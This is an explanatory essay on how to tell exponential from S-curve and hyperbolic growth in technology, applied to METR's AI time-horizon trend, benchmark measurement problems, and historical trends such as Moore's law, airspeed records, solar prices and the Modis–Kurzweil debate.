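# How Likely Is Exponential Technological Growth, and What Does the Answer Mean for Precaution?

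## What does it mean for technology to grow exponentially?

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so a quantity doubles in equal intervals of time. If it takes two years to go from 1 to 2, it takes two more to reach 4 and another two to reach 8. The number of transistors on a computer chip grew in roughly this way for decades, a trend known as Moore's law. Solar power has also grown exponentially for long stretches, and epidemics do so in their early weeks. Today the debate about exponential growth is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI). Economists, forecasters and AI researchers disagree widely on how long any such growth will last.

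The estimate matters for precaution because fast growth leaves less time to notice a harm and respond to it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) lists lost time for safety research and for society's understanding among the reasons that might justify restricting the use of AI to build better AI. Forecasts that are too high can also do harm. RMF24's *Koniec świata w piątek 13 listopada 2026 roku?*, a Polish news report, links the population alarms of the 1960s and 1970s to compulsory sterilisation in South Asia.

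### Four shapes of growth

Write $A$ for the level of a technology, on whatever scale, and $dA/dt$ for the speed at which it rises. Economists often connect the two with a single equation, which is also where Ord begins:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here $k$ is a constant, and the exponent $r$ fixes how much the speed depends on the level already reached.

When $r = 0$, the speed of growth does not depend on the level. The quantity gains the same amount every year, so growth is linear: $A(t) = A_0 + kt$, where $A_0$ is the starting value. When $r = 1$, the speed is proportional to the level, so the percentage rate stays at $k$ and growth is exponential: $A(t) = A_0e^{kt}$, where $e$ is about 2.718. Exponents between 0 and 1 give curves that eventually rise above every straight line but fall below every exponential.

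Above $r = 1$ the percentage rate itself climbs as the level climbs. This is hyperbolic growth, and its formula reaches infinity at a finite date, $t^*$. For $r = 2$ it takes a simple form:

$$A(t) = A_0\,\frac{t^*}{t^* - t}$$

Logistic growth, the S-curve, needs one more term, a brake that starts out tiny and ends up dominant:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA - \frac{kA^2}{K} \qquad\text{with the solution}\qquad A(t) = \frac{K}{1 + \frac{K - A_0}{A_0}e^{-kt}}$$

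$K$ is the ceiling on $A$. While $A$ is much smaller than $K$, the ceiling barely slows growth, and the curve looks exponential. The yearly increase in $A$ is greatest at the inflection point, where $A = K/2$, and then falls.

Start all four at 1, and choose the constants so that each reaches 2 in year 10:

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 10) | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
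| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 20 |
| 30 | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | no value |
| 60 | 7 | 64 | 9.4 | no value |

The columns differ by at most 0.2 for the first ten years. In year 19 the hyperbola is more than five times as high as the exponential, and in year 20 its formula divides by zero. The S-curve passes its inflection point in year 27.

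To turn a growth rate into a doubling time, divide the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) by $k$. For a rate $g$ quoted per year, as in "7% a year", the exact version is

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1 + g)}$$

For growth rates under about 10% a year, dividing 70 by the percentage gives the approximate doubling time in years. Growth of 2% a year means doubling in about 35 years, and 7% means doubling in about ten. At 41%, which is too high for this rule, doubling takes about two years. A quantity that doubles every seven months multiplies by about 3.3 in a year, and one that doubles every four months multiplies by 8. Exponential growth can also be slow, as in a savings account that earns 1% a year and takes about 70 years to double.

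Successive doubling times also distinguish the shapes, at least with clean data. They stay equal for the exponential, lengthen for the straight line (10 years in the table, then 20, then 40), and shrink for the hyperbola (10 years, then 5, then 2.5).

A hyperbola can fit real data for a long time, even though nobody expects a real quantity to reach infinity. The famous case is world population. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two students fitted a hyperbola to 24 population estimates spanning two thousand years, and their formula reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Von Foerster did not believe that population would become infinite, as Time (1960) reported. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the forecast stayed remarkably accurate until about 1993, when population began to fall behind it. The world now has about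 8.3 billion people, according to the Slovenian news report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, in which the mathematician and biologist Joel Cohen points out that the percentage growth rate had peaked by the early 1960s. That was some thirty years before total population visibly left the curve.

A longer series shows two of the shapes in succession. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that population first grew exponentially, doubling about every two thousand years. The growth rate then gradually rose, and from around 1700 population followed a hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2030. Ord suggests reading such a date as a sign of where the model must break down, because something outside the equation must take over before then. A model that holds only for a limited period can still describe that period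 better than its rivals.

### What gets measured

Technology has no natural unit, so any claim about its growth depends on the measure chosen. Engineers usually measure physical performance, such as transistors per chip, calculations per second, or the share of sunlight that a solar panel turns into electricity. That share cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot grow exponentially for long. Others track cost, such as the price of a watt of solar capacity or of a given amount of computing. If a price halves at regular intervals, the amount that a fixed sum buys doubles each time, and so grows exponentially.

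To measure technology as a whole, economists use output or productivity, which is output relative to inputs. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of how people argue about long-run technological change, Fisher and Severini (2025) call productivity perhaps the closest available proxy for what futurists mean by progress. The proxy is rough because productivity reflects an invention only once firms use it, and it can miss benefits that nobody pays for.

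The most widely used measure specific to AI is the time horizon, from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed with a given reliability. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it has an even chance of completing a software task that takes an expert two hours. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the AI itself works. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter for the same model.

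Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a guide from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, sets out the procedure. METR has people do the tasks, to learn how long each one takes, and runs each model around eight times on every task. For each model it then fits a logistic curve that gives the probability of success against the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the length at which that curve crosses 50%. (This S-curve runs over task length and not over calendar time, so it implies nothing about whether progress will level off.)

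METR found that the horizon had risen exponentially across generations of models. But METR (2026) has since enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, dropping 15 and revising 53, so comparing old and new figures mixes progress in the models with changes to the test. Ord notes that the suite's longest tasks take a person about 16 hours, which also limits how long a horizon it can measure.

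Epoch AI's own measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score for each model. A statistical model uses the benchmark results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, and places both on a common scale. Researchers can then compare models that took different tests and follow progress after an old test has become too easy. The size of one point on the index is set by convention, so a 10% higher score does not mean that a model is 10% more capable.

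Whether a technology grows exponentially depends on how it is measured, so calling it "exponential" without naming the measure conveys very little. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the rating that chess players use. But as Ord points out, Elo is the logarithm of an underlying measure of strength, which determines the odds that one player beats another. A program that gains 100 Elo points every year improves linearly on the rating scale, while its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 every year, which is exponential growth. Both descriptions are correct. The same applies to AI in general, where a steady annual gain on a capability index and a steady doubling of the time horizon may describe the same process.

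Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in METR's suite, however long they were. According to Ord, such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, since the suite does not test for them.

### Three claims under one name

Someone who says that technology grows exponentially may be making any of these claims:

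- One measured trend, such as the time horizon or the price of solar panels, will continue for some number of years.
- Technology as a whole will keep growing at a constant percentage rate.
- Growth will speed up until it is explosive, which in economics means world output rising by more than 30% a year. Output now grows by about 3% a year and doubles in some 23 years; at 30% it would double in under three.

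People have shifted between these meanings for more than a century. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general from the doubling of coal extraction. He later extended the law to thought itself, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of ever-accelerating progress towards a "singularity", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Fisher and Severini, who trace this history, credit the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge with the first published claim, in 1983, that such a singularity was inevitable. Ten years later, in a paper for NASA, Vinge gave three driving forces: the general acceleration of technology, machines that design better machines, and the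 human wish to get ahead of competitors.

Rapid growth in one technology does not imply equally rapid growth in technology as a whole. The growth rate of an economy is an average over its industries, weighted by their share of spending. Suppose an industry with 5% of spending raises its output by 40% a year while everything else grows by 2%. The total grows by 3.9%. If the industry's prices fall as fast as its output rises, its share stays at 5%, and the total keeps growing at 3.9% however many times the industry's output doubles. Something like this seems to have happened with computing. Fisher and Severini cite research on why productivity growth slowed in most industrialised countries during the same decades that chips improved so quickly. Conversely, technology as a whole could keep growing at a constant rate while every individual technology levels off, provided that new ones take over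 in time. This is the core of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns".

Steady growth and explosive growth are mutually exclusive, since the growth rate cannot both stay where it is until 2050 and rise tenfold by then. A forecaster who gives 60% to steady growth therefore has at most 40% left for explosive growth, and some of that has to go to the possibility that progress slows. Fisher and Severini describe the possible futures as a race between innovations and bottlenecks. Bottlenecks may hold innovation back until technology stagnates, the two may keep pace, or innovations may pull ahead, with each making the next one easier. A few more years of one impressive trend are compatible with any of these outcomes.

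Evidence that growth is speeding up also does not show how far it will go. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. This is faster than exponential growth, but even if the pattern continued forever, the measure would still be finite at every date. A change of pace can also be dangerous even if the growth curve keeps the same shape. If AI made research ten times faster and altered nothing else, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

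So we can't infer much about other kinds of growth from the probability that one trend will continue. In a made-up example, two forecasters both give the time-horizon trend a 90% chance of lasting two more years. One puts the chance of explosive growth within a few decades at 5% if the trend lasts and 1% if it breaks, which comes to 4.6% overall. The other puts it at 50% and 10%, which comes to 46%. Their overall forecasts differ tenfold because they disagree about the effect of longer time horizons on the growth of everything else.

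## Why can't early data show whether a trend will level off?

Both forecasters in that example gave the time-horizon trend a 90% chance of lasting two more years. They could not have got that number from the trend's own data, because an S-curve well below its ceiling is so close to an exponential that ordinary measurement error hides the difference. By the time the difference is clear, the curve is near its midpoint, where yearly gains start to shrink.

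### How small the difference is

Dividing the logistic equation by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

This rate is lower than the exponential's constant rate $k$ by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling already reached. It is 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling and 10% lower at 10%.

Rearranging the solution shows how much warning that gives:

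$$\frac{A}{K - A} = \frac{A_0}{K - A_0}\,e^{kt}$$

The left side compares the level already reached with the distance still to go. It doubles once every initial doubling time, all the way up the curve. At 10% of the ceiling it is 1/9, and at the midpoint it is 1, so the S-curve needs $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2, initial doubling times to get from one to the other. The level lags by the same percentage as the rate, compared with an exponential that matched the curve at the very start:

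| Share of ceiling reached | Rate and level below the exponential's by | Initial doubling times left to the midpoint | The same, if one doubling takes four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 | 27 months |
| 5% | 5% | 4.2 | 17 months |
| 10% | 10% | 3.2 | 13 months |
| 25% | 25% | 1.6 | 6 months |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

In practice the gap is smaller still, because nobody knows the initial rate in advance. An analyst fits the exponential's rate to the whole series, and a rate slightly below the initial one hides most of the slowdown. For example, an S-curve that climbs from 0.1% to 10% of its ceiling grows a hundredfold. If it is measured without error at five evenly spaced times over that climb, the best-fitting exponential passes within 3% of all five measurements. Over the next period of the same length, that exponential grows about a hundredfold again, while the S-curve grows about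 ninefold.

Nobody measures AI capability to within 3%. In January 2026 METR estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 214 minutes, with a confidence interval from 117 to 480, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. At the midpoint of an S-curve, a model's time horizon would be half of what the exponential predicted. If METR measured such a horizon, an interval this wide would still include the exponential's prediction.

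Measuring more models is of limited help because they all attempt the same tasks, so if METR has the human time for a task wrong, the error affects every model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks METR's analysis to allow for such errors. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons equally does not change their growth rate. This is reassuring about the trend so far, but an S-curve's growth rate has also changed by only 10% when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people did the harder tasks, which might alter the doubling time. If they did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, which would flatten the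 trend at the top of the chart.

Estimating a ceiling from a slowdown is even less reliable. Suppose the latest growth rate is measured at 5% below the early one, with an error of 10 percentage points either way. The true change then lies between a 5% rise and a 15% fall. A 15% fall would put the ceiling at about seven times the current level, but if the rate hasn't fallen at all, there may be no ceiling. METR's margin of error is wider. For models since 2023, it estimates a doubling time of 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, so the growth rate could be about 20% higher or lower.

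Knowledge from outside the data series can help estimate where a trend will level off. An epidemiologist who knows how many people are susceptible to a disease has a rough idea of the ceiling while case numbers are still tiny. Nobody has a comparable figure for the longest task an AI model could complete.

### How errors in the rate compound

Even someone who assumes exponential growth has to choose a rate. In January 2026 METR fitted its trend to three stretches of data, on the original tasks and on the enlarged suite. Extending each fit for two years gives very different forecasts:

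| Models released from | Doubling time, original tasks | Growth in two years | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold | 196 days | 13-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 21-fold | 131 days | 48-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 100-fold | 89 days | 300-fold |

The longest doubling time is 2.2 times the shortest, but the forecasts differ by a factor of 23. Growth of 13-fold from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes gives tasks of about 70 hours, or less than two working weeks, while 300-fold growth gives tasks of 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks.

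Changing the tasks alone roughly tripled the two-year forecast based on models since 2024. Although the models themselves had not changed, the new suite lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend. The 2019 row changes little, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. The table shows the January fits, from before METR revised its figures in March 2026.

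The shorter doubling times at the bottom of the table may mean that progress has sped up, or they may partly be noise. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) examined Claude Opus 4.6, the model that did most to suggest acceleration, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, the leader two months earlier, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. The faster rate has held up since. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) cites METR's November update for a doubling every three to four months since 2024, compared with about seven months since 2019. If both figures are right, the trend since 2019 has not been a single exponential, and extending the long-run average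 would understate recent growth.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani published *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had also fitted an S-curve in its original study, but had found an inflection point far in the future.

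The new curve seemed to fit much better than METR's exponential. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for the exponential. This error is the squared gap in minutes between the curve and each AI model's measurement, averaged over the models. But we can't tell from this comparison which shape is right, for reasons that Ge and colleagues largely acknowledge.

Each curve did best on the error measure used to fit it. METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of half the horizon counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. The three researchers minimised errors in minutes, which makes the fit depend almost entirely on the strongest models. In METR's original figures, the first GPT-4 has a horizon of 5.4 minutes, and an error of half that adds about 7 to the sum of squares. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a horizon of 173 minutes, and an error of a tenth of that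 adds about 300. So the score of 27 mostly means that the S-curve passes close to the last few models.

The S-curve also has an extra parameter, with three (ceiling, steepness and midpoint) to the exponential's two. An S-curve with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential, so by the same measure of error the best S-curve can never fit noticeably worse than the best exponential, even if the true trend is exponential. A fair test would have compared the curves on models that weren't used to fit either one. The 15 data points were too few to set any aside, and the researchers judged both curves on the data used to fit them.

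The two curves typically miss the data points by about 5 and 18 minutes, the square roots of 27 and 340. That 13-minute difference means little because the data points are so uncertain. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes.

Ge and colleagues had a further argument, which doesn't depend on the better fit. They suggest that the time horizon is a product of separate technologies, each with its own S-curve:

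$$h = \gamma_1 B\,(1 + \gamma_2 R)$$

Here $h$ is the horizon, $B$ is the capability of the base model, $R$ is the contribution of training the model to reason step by step, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants. $B$ and $R$ each follow an S-curve over time, and $R$ applies only to models with that training.

When quantities are multiplied together, their percentage growth rates add up (exactly, if the rates are continuous). Suppose three components each double every year at first, so their product grows eightfold a year. After the first component levels off, the product grows fourfold a year. After the second does, it grows twofold, and after the third, it stops growing. The paper proves a general version for any number of equal S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. If a new component starts to grow just as an old one levels off, the product can look like a steady exponential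 even though none of its components is one.

On this reading, larger models and more data drove the early growth in capability, and reasoning took over after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Until about July 2026, the combined model gives much the same forecast as METR's exponential, and then it flattens. This levelling off is one of the model's assumptions, because the model has no third component. The forecast therefore depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning arrives, which the paper leaves to experts in the field to judge.

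The paper's abstract says that the data does not support exponential growth, even in the shorter term. But the paper also calls continued exponential improvement plausible, and describes its purpose as showing how fragile existing forecasts are, rather than making a rigorous forecast of its own. Both curves fitted the data available in early 2026, which supports the conclusion that forecasts are fragile but not the suggestion that growth had already begun to level off.

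Later models went far above the simple S-curve. On METR's original figures, the curve's midpoint falls between o3 (April 2025, 94 minutes) and Grok 4 (July 2025, 109 minutes). An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, so the ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, reached more than three times that. METR then put Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, nearly five times the ceiling. The comparison is not quite fair, because the later measurements come from the enlarged suite. Raising the ceiling by 55%, the amount by which the new suite raised GPT-5's estimate, puts it at about 310 minutes, close to the lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate for Mythos is still three times as high.

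Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses this episode as its main example of people announcing too early that an exponential is ending and becoming a sigmoid, or S-curve. It proposes Lindy's law, under which a poorly understood trend should last about as long again as it already has. The failure is evidence against a ceiling of 200 minutes, but very little evidence against a ceiling of 100 hours. At 16 hours, the trend would have covered only 16% of the distance to that higher ceiling and would still be growing at 84% of its initial rate. The exponential with a seven-month doubling time also did badly. Starting from 173 minutes in November 2025, it would have reached only about four hours by the following February.

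### How a test can bend the curve

Many AI benchmarks score models by the percentage of questions they get right. Such a score cannot pass 100%, so it has to level off even if the models keep improving at the same pace.

METR's own statistical model shows how this happens. In its simplest form, a model with a time horizon of $h$ succeeds on a task that takes a person time $t$ with probability

$$p = \frac{h}{h + t}$$

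This fits the published figures for Claude Mythos Preview, which has a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success and about four hours at 80%. If a test consisted entirely of one-hour tasks, models whose horizon doubled at regular intervals from 7.5 minutes to eight hours would score 11%, 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%. The gain per doubling would rise from 9 points to 17 and then fall back to 9. Plotted over time, the scores would follow an S-curve, even though the horizon grew exponentially throughout. The inflection point would come when the horizon reached one hour, and it would be due entirely to the choice of one-hour tasks.

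When models saturate a test, researchers usually write a harder one, but they cannot compare its scores with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* credits METR with avoiding this problem. METR combined three sets of tasks, from steps that take a person a second to research problems that take an expert eight hours, and put them all on one scale based on how long they take people. The scale has no upper limit, but METR has a limited supply of tasks. It needs enough tasks that a model fails to find where the model's success rate drops to 50%. The enlarged suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and had estimated how long the other 26 would take.

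The tasks run out above about 16 hours. If a model solves nearly all of them, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, and one extra success or failure can move that point by many hours. This could hide a real slowdown or produce a jump by chance. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the same tasks are still far from exhausted if the threshold is 80% success. The 80% horizon is therefore better for detecting a slowdown, at least until models exhaust the tasks at that threshold too.

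METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Another measure gave the opposite impression for years. OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its base models, which measures how well a model predicts text after only the first stage of training (lower is better). TheZvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for a better score for the larger GPT-4.5. Over the same period, the time horizon rose from four minutes to about six hours. Someone who followed only perplexity would have concluded in late 2025 that progress had stopped. Perplexity then improved greatly, starting with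 GPT-5.3. According to TheZvi, it had stayed flat because most of the progress came from later stages of training, which it doesn't measure. Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no measure on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree does for temperature. Scores can usually rank models, but they can't show how much better one model is than another. So the shape of the curve, including any bend, depends on the scale chosen, as it does with chess ratings. If Lewis is right, it makes little sense to ask whether general AI capability is levelling off. We can still ask whether models will soon complete month-long software projects, or how often researchers have to step in.

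### Success on real research tasks

Most of METR's tasks differ from ordinary work in ways that help the models. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists several differences that METR itself has pointed out: a computer can score every task, none involves other people or agents, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Progress on such tasks could continue while progress on messier work slows down.

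In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the futurist and novelist Naam argued that this is happening. He used figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how often AI agents succeed at the companies' internal research tasks. Agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. He then estimated the time horizons METR's tests would show for the same models, using a rule of thumb that converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons. His estimates were 33 times the internal figure for OpenAI and 41 times the one for Google. METR had expected some gap, because its task times come from generally skilled programmers and a specialist may be up to ten times faster, but it had not expected one this large.

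A constant gap would only delay the trend. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam concedes this and notes that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. The argument for a slowdown depends on his other claim, that the gap is widening. His evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months is about one doubling time on that trend, so this evidence amounts to a single missing doubling at one company.

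In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the results for longer tasks look less like a slowdown. From March to October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These numbers and Naam's can both be right. Suppose we treat the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and draw a logistic curve through each month's pair of success rates. The 50% horizon then rises from about 54 minutes in March to 141 in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 17, a pace at which doubling would take about a year and a half. The calculation is rough, because it rests on four numbers and extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group. But it shows how agents could improve quickly at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones.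 Whether progress looks exponential then depends on the success rate required, and someone who needs reliable work has reason to prefer Naam's numbers.

The average success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing code to run finished models for users. If researchers split their requests evenly between the two, the average is 52%. If they come to trust the agents and three-quarters of their requests are for the harder tasks, the average falls to about 39%, even though the agents are as good as before. METR's trend avoids this problem because METR gives every model the same tasks, but those tasks are less realistic.

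Naam also cites evidence against a general slowdown. METR estimates that Anthropic's internal capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. But the index is built from benchmarks, so it cannot show what happens on real work. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their best arguments concern the speed and scale of AI progress, not its direction. That seems true of Naam's evidence too, since his data show agents improving, though far behind the benchmarks and perhaps more slowly.

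The work that matters most for speeding up AI research may be the hardest to track. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment, such as designing new tests for AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models had still improved, with METR rating newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But two verbal ratings are not enough to establish a growth curve, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

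## How long have exponential trends in technology lasted?

If a trend's own data can't show when it will level off, forecasters can look at how long earlier trends lasted, but the record is mixed. Moore's law ran for about four decades before it slowed. The airspeed record rose for seventy years and has not moved in the fifty years since. Solar power kept growing for years while forecasters predicted that it was about to level off. The share of people in the United States who use the internet grew more slowly as it neared its limit, as any percentage must, but only after it had passed the ceiling that a specialist in S-curves had expected.

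### Four well-known trends

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later ran the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. Prices fell as transistors shrank. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses a 38-year series in which the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year, halving every 17 months. The price of computer memory fell almost as fast over 37 years. According to *The future of growth* (2017), an essay on physical and economic limits, computing power grew fastest between about 1990 and 2005, and its growth rate has since declined. Chips are still improving, but chipmakers have needed more and more research to keep the trend going.

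The first official airspeed record, set in 1906, was 41 km/h. In July 1976 an American SR-71 reconnaissance plane reached 3,530 km/h, so the record had doubled about every 11 years on average. No crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines has officially beaten that speed. Astral Codex Ten describes the climb as three or four generations of technology, starting with propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each generation until it reached its limits, then replaced it with a better one. The last generation reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and there was too little economic or political will to develop another.

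Solar power is the standard example of the opposite mistake, expecting an exponential trend to end too early. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost $0.82, according to Farmer and Lafond, so the price had halved about every five years. Installations also grew quickly, but the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* kept forecasting that they would soon level off. Expecting a trend to weaken like this is called trend damping, and Astral Codex Ten ranks these forecasts among the worst cases of seeing an S-curve too early. The fall in prices also seemed to end in the 2000s, when solar power became more expensive for a few years, partly because materials cost more, but prices then fell again.

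Internet use shows how hard it is to estimate a ceiling, even when one certainly exists. In *The end of the internet rush* (2005), Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who has fitted S-curves to many trends, put the share of people online at 68% in the United States, 45% in Europe and 8% elsewhere, and said the boom years were over. According to Fisher and Severini, he expected internet use to settle at around 72%.

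Other data from that year seemed to support Modis's forecast. Ipsos' *Internet Adoption Slowing*, a market research report, found that the global online population grew by 5% in 2005, after 20% the year before. The Mail & Guardian reported that regular use in the United States was flat at 71%. Modis was right that growth would slow, but his ceiling of 72% was too low. About 92% of Americans now use the internet, and Fisher and Severini say that the share is still rising. They add that Modis had called his forecast notional rather than scientific.

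### Does the next technology always arrive?

The airspeed record stopped rising when nobody built a successor to the last generation of engines that had raised it. Modis and Ray Kurzweil have argued for about twenty years over whether technology as a whole could stall in the same way.

Under Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, individual technologies level off, but progress across successive technologies is exponential. In an essay on Edge, he calls Moore's law the fifth paradigm of exponential growth in computing, after four earlier kinds of machinery. He attributes this pattern to people using the more capable methods from one stage to create the next, an explanation he gives briefly in *What's Your Law?* (Kurzweil, 2004).

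Modis replies that the succession is an S-curve too. To illustrate the disagreement, suppose every technology improves performance a hundredfold before it levels off. If each takes ten years and a successor is always ready, seven technologies improve performance by a factor of 100 trillion in seventy years. If instead the first takes ten years, the second twenty and the third forty, performance improves only a millionfold in the same seventy years. Each technology brings the same improvement in both cases, so studying any one of them would not settle the argument.

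Both men have drawn on the same data. In 2002 Modis compiled 28 milestones from thirteen sources, from the Big Bang to the internet, and Kurzweil used them in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, describes how he turned the dates into a growth curve. He defined a milestone's importance $I$ as the complexity it added, $\Delta C$, multiplied by the time until the next milestone, $\Delta T$. He then assumed that all the milestones were equally important, which gives

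$$\Delta C = \frac{I}{\Delta T}$$

A milestone followed by another after 50 years therefore adds twice as much complexity as one followed by another after 100 years. Modis fitted both an S-curve and an exponential, and found that they described the data about equally well, except that the exponential was too high at the last point. But they gave very different dates for the next five milestones:

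| Next milestones after the internet | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 |
| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 |
| Fifth | 2515 | 2021 |

The trend is exponential in the number of milestones but hyperbolic in calendar time. Each gap between milestones is a little less than half as long as the one before, so if this pattern continued, infinitely many more milestones would occur within about a year after the fifth.

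Modis argued that none of the five milestones had happened, and counted this as evidence against the singularity. It is evidence against extending the exponential through these milestones, but Kurzweil's own forecast puts the singularity in the mid-2040s. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) then accepted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. It came ten years earlier than his S-curve had predicted and 14 years later than the exponential had. After refitting the curve to human history alone, he expects the next milestone in 2050–2052.

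The result depends on what counts as a milestone. Someone on Kurzweil's side could propose smartphones, gene editing and several advances in machine learning as the missing milestones. Modis recalls being told that Facebook belonged on the list, and asks whether anyone will remember it in a thousand years. He concedes that people remember recent events better than distant ones, and that this alone could make milestones seem more frequent over time. He answers that the greatest milestones are unlikely to be forgotten, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six since the Renaissance. Relying on those six makes forgetting less of a problem, but it also means that very few events determine when the curve turns down.

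Modis's model partly assumes its conclusion, because he fitted a bell-shaped curve to the complexity added by each milestone, and such a curve has to fall after its peak. In his 2025 fit, the peak comes at milestone 13.75, but the last milestone with a measured value is number 13, so he has no observations of the decline. Kurzweil's model has a similar weakness. Whenever a technology levels off, he can treat it as one S-curve in the succession and choose its successor once he knows which technology did well. Fisher and Severini object that models like Modis's take as inputs the important events they are supposed to explain.

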